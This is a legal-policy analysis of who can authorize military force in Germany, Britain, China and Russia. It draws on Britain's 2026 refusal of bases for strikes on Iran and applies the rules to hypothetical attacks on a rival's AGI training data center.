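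A German chancellor with the same plan would have to send the Bundestag a written request stating the mission's area, purpose and legal basis. The emergency exception would be hard to use because 21 days is enough time for a vote. In December 2015, the Bundestag approved a mission against the Islamic State three days after the cabinet did. The need for surprise would not justify skipping the vote either, because the act's secrecy exception is meant to protect people awaiting rescue. The parliamentary agenda would therefore reveal the planned strike to the rival.

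In Germany, a Bundestag majority could not make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful. The constitution limits the armed forces to defense and other purposes it expressly permits, and it bans preparations for a war of aggression. Since 2017, it has also been a crime under German law for leaders to commit an act of aggression that manifestly violates the UN Charter. An official who doubted the self-defense claim would have to consider the risk of prison as well as the political risk. In England, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in 2006 that aggression is a crime under international law but not under English law.

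### Why Britain refused its bases for the first strikes on Iran

Under long-standing agreements, the Pentagon needs Britain's consent to launch operations from Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, or RAF Fairford, an airfield in western England that can host heavy bombers. The United States had planned to use both against Iran. Vibe 107.6's *UK has not agreed to let US strike Iran from British bases* carried a Sky News report that Britain had not given permission, as *The Times* had first disclosed.

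The UK reportedly blocked the request because ministers feared breaching international law by helping with a strike that had no clear legal basis. The New Arab's *UK reportedly blocks US request* attributes this account to *The Times*. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* adds that, according to British media, the decision followed advice from the attorney general, Richard Hermer. The full advice is not public, so the account depends on leaks and ministers' later statements.

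Two rules could have led Hermer to that view. Under the first, a state shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act. Under the second, from a definition the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974, a state itself commits aggression if it lets another use its territory to commit aggression against a third country. According to Just Security, Hermer probably warned of both. Chatham House suggests that merely lending a base might not be enough to make Britain an aggressor under the second rule.

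Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not publicly call the US attack illegal. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), he told the Commons on March 2 that staying out of the first strikes had been "deliberate" and that he believed in a negotiated settlement. In remarks reported in V2 Radio's *Starmer 'stands by' decision not to join in strikes on Iran*, he said he had also asked whether there was a lawful basis and a workable plan, and he called the need for a lawful basis a lesson of Iraq. The junior defense minister Al Carns was later asked whether Britain could have allowed the first strikes from Diego Garcia. He did not answer directly, saying only that an exchange of notes between the two governments covers the base and that Britain considers each proposed use closely (Parallel Parliament, *USA: Military Bases*, 2026).

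*The Times* reported that Donald Trump responded to the refusal by withdrawing his support for Britain's agreement to hand the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius. The war still began on February 28, without the British bases.

### What changed after Iran's retaliation

Britain partly reversed its refusal a day later. Iran had answered the attack with missiles and drones against countries across the region, including several that said they had taken no part in it. Starmer (2026), in *PM statement on Iran*, said Iran had hit airports and hotels where British citizens were staying and had narrowly missed British personnel at a base in Bahrain. Gulf governments had asked for help, and he accepted a US request to use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers.

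The UK's legal basis was collective self-defense. The UK Government (2026) said that states may use or support force when it is necessary, proportionate and the only feasible way to deal with an ongoing armed attack. The permission covered missile facilities involved in attacks on regional allies, and the government promised to notify the UN Security Council. This reasoning did not depend on whether the original US attack was lawful, because Iran could have had a right to defend itself against the United States and still have acted illegally by bombing a hotel in Dubai.

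The distinction between defensive and offensive missions is coherent but hard to apply to an air war. Chatham House points out that the British terms, read literally, would forbid a US pilot flying from Fairford to hit a launcher that threatened only American troops or Israel. The same launcher might fire at Israel one day and at Kuwait the next. Just Security adds that the US military does not keep separate bases, commanders or supply lines for the two kinds of mission, and that Britain may not know enough about US operations to check them. The permission should also end if Iran stops attacking the countries that the permission was meant to protect.

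Critics at home also attacked the position. David Wolfson, the Conservative shadow attorney general, called it "still weak and still wrong", as Rozenberg reports in *UK will defend its allies*.

Britain then widened the permission but kept the principle. The House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* records that on March 20 the government extended the permission to missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Ten days earlier, Carns had told members of Parliament that Britain judges requests case by case and considers their legal basis, according to Parallel Parliament's *Iran: Military Bases* (2026). An answer published by the UK Parliament (2026) repeated that policy in June.

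Starmer was still prime minister when fighting resumed in July. Al Arabiya's *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases* (2026) reports that his ministers decided to keep the policy, and that Andy Burnham, who replaced him a few days later, agreed. US aircraft could therefore still fly from the two bases against missile threats and sites used to target the strait. British officials worried about Trump's threats to bomb bridges and power plants, which could have made the legal problem worse.

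### Could an ally's refusal stop a strike on the data center?

Britain would have at least as much reason to refuse Option C as it had to refuse the first strikes on Iran. Iran and Israel had exchanged attacks for years, whereas the rival in the hypothetical case has attacked nobody. If the president asked to use RAF Fairford to stop the rival's training run, Britain's attorney general would find no armed attack to justify the action.

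If the rival retaliated by firing missiles at British territory or at countries that had stayed out of the conflict, Britain could let US bombers attack the launchers. That argument would not justify letting them finish destroying the data center, because the missiles had not come from there. A careful rival might hit only the US forces that had attacked it. Britain would then have no attack on itself or a neutral country to defend against, so the reasoning of March 2026 would not apply.

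Other allies have their own controls. A 1960 agreement requires the United States to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, unless the operations are to defend Japan. Germany hosts Ramstein, an air base that relays signals for US drone missions. In July 2025 its Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis who wanted Germany to do more to stop US drone strikes. But the court accepted that Germany may have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a close enough connection to German territory and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. A single missile strike would probably not meet that test, but Option D might if it repeatedly hit civilian sites.

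Allies can also withhold intelligence. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought the US strikes on them were illegal. For Option A, losing access to a British agent inside the data center could matter more than losing the use of an airfield.

The president could carry out Option C without any of this help, by firing from submarines or sending bombers from the United States. In June 2025, B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back. Ten weeks of bombing would be much harder to sustain from that distance. Option D would need nearby runways, fuel and permission to cross other countries' airspace, and each government that provided them would have to decide whether its own law allowed it to take part.

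## How do China and Russia authorize such action?

The leaders of China and Russia could order any of the four options quickly, and their legislatures are unlikely to stop them. Both constitutions give lawmakers a role in decisions about war, but in practice China's lawmakers follow the Communist Party, and the upper house of Russia's parliament approved force in Syria and Ukraine on the day the president asked. These rules matter to a US president because either government could attack an American AI program, and either would have to authorize any response to a US attack.

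### Who decides on war in China?

Under the constitution, as translated in China Daily's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), four institutions share these decisions:

- The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, decides on "issues concerning war and peace". It normally meets once a year.
- The NPC's Standing Committee decides on mobilization. Between NPC sessions it can also decide to declare a state of war, but only after an armed attack on China or to honor a treaty of common defense.
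- The president announces a state of war or a mobilization after the NPC or its Standing Committee has decided on it.
- The Central Military Commission leads the armed forces. Its chair answers to the NPC and the Standing Committee.

The Standing Committee could not declare a state of war over an American training run, because a training run is not an armed attack. It could, however, call a special session of the full NPC, which can declare a state of war without an armed attack.

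But China's leaders might not think they needed a declared state of war. The constitution does not settle whether one night of missile strikes is a question of "war and peace" or an ordinary military order. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), in China Daily's translation, supports the second reading by giving the commission "unified command" of the armed forces and the power to decide military strategy. In 1979, under an earlier constitution, China invaded Vietnam and fought for about a month without declaring a state of war. Historians attribute the decision to invade to Deng Xiaoping and other party leaders.

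In China Daily's translation, Article 21 of the same law puts the armed forces under the Communist Party's leadership. Xi Jinping is the party's general secretary, the country's president and chair of the commission. As chair, he formally answers to the NPC, which re-elected him in March 2023 by 2,952 votes to 0.

That vote does not show how freely Xi's colleagues argue with him in private. A general might warn him that attacking the United States would end in disaster, but no general's position is secure. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice chairs, officially for corruption.

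### Could an AI breakthrough threaten China's "development interests"?

Under Article 47 of China's National Defense Law, as revised in 2020, the state mobilizes when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" (China Daily's translation) come under threat. The revision added development interests to the list. *China mulls defence law amendments amid profound changes in the world* (Liu and Liu, 2020) connected the change to China's growing interests overseas. *New national defense law to protect China’s development interests* (Song, 2020) argued that the army had become much more capable and needed to do more to defend such interests.

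The articles on mobilization do not define the phrase, so a foreign AI breakthrough could fit it. If Chinese leaders expected AGI to determine which economies grew, they could argue that an American monopoly on AGI threatened China's development. The claim would be stronger if Washington also kept China from buying the chips it needed to catch up.

Mobilization would help China compete but would not authorize an attack. Under Article 51, the state could requisition private equipment and buildings, which might include data centers, to speed up its own AI program. A separate article on military activity abroad mentions safeguarding "overseas interests", along with peacekeeping and counterterrorism. But it requires the armed forces to act under other Chinese laws and respect the principles of the UN Charter, so the legal authority for a strike would have to come from elsewhere.

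JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) reports that the revision gave the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for defense work it had shared with the State Council, China's cabinet. This somewhat overstates the change, because the State Council still leads economic mobilization and defense research, though it does not command the forces that would fire the missiles.

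### The Anti-Secession Law reaches only Taiwan

China's clearest written authorization for force in advance is the Anti-Secession Law of 2005. Under Article 8, in the translation in CSIS's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), China may use "non-peaceful means" in three situations:

- "Taiwan independence" forces cause Taiwan to secede from China.
- A major incident occurs that would lead to Taiwan's secession.
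- The possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

The State Council and the Central Military Commission decide on the use of force and carry it out, then "promptly report" to the NPC's Standing Committee. The law sets no deadline for the committee to approve or end the operation. In the English text, the state "shall" use such means, but the Chinese character *de* usually means "may" in statutes, so the law probably leaves the leaders a choice.

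All three situations concern Taiwan's separation from China, and the law treats the dispute as an internal Chinese affair. An American AGI program does not fit any of them unless it is connected with Taiwan. Chinese lawyers could argue that a US military equipped with AGI would make reunification permanently impossible, which would satisfy the third condition. The argument is strained, because a stronger American military would make conquest harder but would not rule out a negotiated agreement. During a war over Taiwan, however, the law could support a strike on a US data center that was helping to defend the island, because Article 8 does not limit where force may be used.

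China uses the law without going to war. CSIS's *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan* notes that China has increasingly cited it to discourage foreign support for Taiwan. In June 2024, the government also relied on the law when announcing rules for punishing supporters of Taiwanese independence as criminals.

### What is public about Chinese secret operations

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows intelligence agencies to use "necessary" means at home and abroad, and requires citizens and organizations to support their work. It also puts the Central Military Commission in charge of military intelligence. The law requires approval for some kinds of surveillance, but it does not mention sabotage or specify who would have to approve an operation like Option A.

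For Option B, the commission could use the Cyberspace Force, a military branch that has reported directly to it since April 2024. The National Defense Law commits the state to protecting its activities and assets in cyberspace. Neither law specifies which official may order an attack on a foreign network or whom that official must inform.

Most evidence of what China does in practice comes from its opponents. US agencies say the Volt Typhoon hackers entered American infrastructure networks to prepare for disruptive attacks in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, China already prepares in peacetime for operations like Option B, but that would not show who approved the intrusions.

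### Russia's rule of consent

Article 102 of Russia's constitution gives the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, the power to decide whether the armed forces may operate abroad. Parliament has since passed several laws that make it easier for the president to act.

A March 2006 law allows Russia's president to send troops abroad against terrorists after getting a resolution from the Federation Council. A second law, that July, let him send special units of the FSB, the domestic security service, against terrorists and their bases in other countries. The Federation Council gave Vladimir Putin consent for such operations the same month, after militants in Iraq murdered Russian embassy staff.

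Russia uses the terrorist label broadly, although an AI laboratory is not a terrorist base. In 2022 Russia put Meta, an American company that also trains AI models, on the country's official list of terrorists and extremists. The underlying court ruling concerned extremism rather than terrorism, so the listing alone would not bring Meta's data centers under the 2006 laws.

In 2008 Russia fought Georgia without obtaining the Federation Council's consent first. The next year President Dmitry Medvedev had the law changed. Fedorov (2009), in *Medvedev’s amendments to the law on defence*, lists four purposes for which it allowed troops to go abroad:

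- to counter an attack on Russian forces stationed there;
- to counter or prevent an armed attack on another country that had asked for help;
- to protect Russian citizens from an armed attack;
- to fight piracy and protect shipping.

The Moscow Times' *Medvedev gets right to send troops abroad* connects the law to the war with Georgia, where most people in the two breakaway regions held Russian passports.

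The Federation Council then gave Medvedev standing consent on December 16, 2009. Xinhua's *Russian president granted sole right to deploy troops abroad* (2009) reports that the president could now decide alone whether to use troops overseas to protect the interests of the state and its citizens. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Removes Constitutional Constraints on Military Intervention Abroad*, a critical commentary, calls this "a constitutional coup". The criticism is fair, because the Federation Council's power to consent means little if it can consent once to every future war.

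Putin still asked for new consent before later wars, perhaps because a unanimous vote is politically useful. He did so for Syria on September 30, 2015. *Russian parliament grants Putin right to use military in Syria* reports that the speaker unexpectedly announced a closed session and members approved Putin's request 162 to 0. Russian aircraft began bombing the same day.

On February 22, 2022, Putin sent the Federation Council a request under Article 102. He cited new treaties with the two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine, according to the Kremlin's *Vladimir Putin submits proposal to Federation Council to approve resolution authorising use* (2022). The council consented the same day. Żochowski (2022), in *(Un)limited mandate to deploy armed forces outside Russia*, points out that the resolution named no area and left that choice to the president. Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine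 two days later. If the consent is still in force, a lawyer could cite its open wording to justify an attack elsewhere, but the treaties in Putin's request suggest that it was meant for Ukraine.

Russian troops have also acted without the Federation Council's consent. They seized government buildings in Crimea on February 27, 2014, two days before the council voted to give it. The council withdrew its consent in June, but the European Court of Human Rights later found that Russian troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine by August. Moscow denied this at the time.

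Russia's president may not need consent if he claims to be defending the country. The Law on Defense, in the 2019 version published as КонсультантПлюс's *Об обороне* (1996), lets him order military operations in response to aggression or an "immediate threat" of it, and that clause does not require a vote first.

### What Russia changed in 2026

A Russian law that took effect on June 5, 2026, authorizes Russia's president to use the armed forces to protect Russians arrested or prosecuted by foreign or international courts. It covers courts whose jurisdiction is based on neither a treaty with Russia nor a binding UN Security Council resolution. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *New Law Gives Kremlin Expanded Power to Use Force to Defend Russians* quotes Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the lower house, who called Western justice "an instrument of repression".

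In Völkerrechtsblog's *Threatening the Use of Force?* (2026), an anonymous Russian human rights lawyer argues that the law is mainly meant to deter states from arresting Russian officials. The International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for Putin in 2023. The lawyer accepts that parliament passed the law properly but thinks an armed rescue from a lawful trial would violate the UN Charter. A similar US statute, passed in 2002, lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the ICC.

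Even a broad reading of the Russian law would not cover an attack on an American data center. Such a reading might allow Putin to send troops to free a Russian engineer whom US police had arrested for stealing AI secrets.

Russia's 1996 law on foreign intelligence puts the agencies that carry out secret operations under the president's direction. One of their stated aims, creating conditions that help Russia's security policy succeed, is broad enough to include sabotage. The Czech government said in 2021 that Russian military intelligence had blown up an ammunition depot in 2014, killing two people. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. Russia denied responsibility in both cases. The depot explosion resembles Option A, and NotPetya shows how an operation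 like Option B could spread far beyond its target.

### How each state's words compare with its conduct

China officially rejects preventive force. In a 2005 paper on UN reform, it opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51 and said states may use force only with Security Council approval or in self-defense "under armed attack". It wanted the Council, not individual states, to deal with urgent threats. In its defense papers, China promises not to attack unless attacked.

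Chinese military writing leaves more room for striking first. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese officers published in English in 2005, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a military one. The textbook argues that if another country violates China's sovereignty politically, China may fire first on the battlefield. China called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a counterattack in self-defense, but it also wanted to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia. The textbook and the war suggest that Chinese leaders could describe a first strike as defensive, although the textbook is not government policy and the war took place nearly half a century ago.

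Russia has been less consistent. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in 2004, Russia's chief of the general staff said it would strike terrorist bases preventively anywhere in the world. In February 2022, a deputy defense minister asking for consent to use force said Russia would act "in order to prevent acts of aggression", according to The Moscow Times (2022). Putin invoked Article 51 when he announced the invasion, and that May he called the invasion a preemptive response.

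China and Russia both condemned the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and both opposed the larger war of 2026. Putin called the 2025 attack "unprovoked aggression", though he had defended his own invasion of Ukraine with much the same claim of a growing threat. China's position fits its published doctrine better than Russia's does, but China gave up little by taking it, because the targets were in Iran. Beijing would find that position harder to keep if an American laboratory were about to finish AGI.

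### If the data center were in Texas

Suppose instead that an American company is training the AGI system in Texas, and that China and Russia fear the result. The table shows the formal steps each government would face.

| Option | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| A: Sabotage by an intelligence agency | The National Intelligence Law names no approval step for sabotage | President directs the agencies; no vote |
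| B: Military cyber operation | Order from the Central Military Commission | Order from the president; consent arguable if the operators stay in Russia |
| C: One-night strike | Order from the commission; an NPC decision if the leaders treat the strike as a question of war | Federation Council consent, or a claim of an immediate threat |
| D: Ten-week air campaign | Same as Option C; the Standing Committee decides on any mobilization | Same as Option C; the president reports any martial law to parliament at once |

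None of these steps would use up the 21 days. The Federation Council took less than a day in both 2015 and 2022. China's Standing Committee usually meets about every two months, but in July 2023 it called a special session with one day's notice and replaced the foreign minister. Neither country has a counterpart to the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, so Option D would face no fixed legal deadline.

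A US president could also order Option C without a prior vote, so the formal difference at the start is small. It grows afterwards because American lawmakers can vote against a war the president wants, as they did in June 2026, and can refuse to fund it. Chinese and Russian lawmakers have similar budget powers on paper but have shown no sign of using them against a war their leader chose. Doubts about whether the attack would work and fear of American retaliation would restrain Xi or Putin far more than these rules.

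If the United States carried out Option C against China or Russia, that country would have a much easier legal case for responding. An American missile strike would be an armed attack, which would allow China's Standing Committee to declare a state of war between NPC sessions. Under Russian law, the strike would count as aggression, and the president could order military operations at once.
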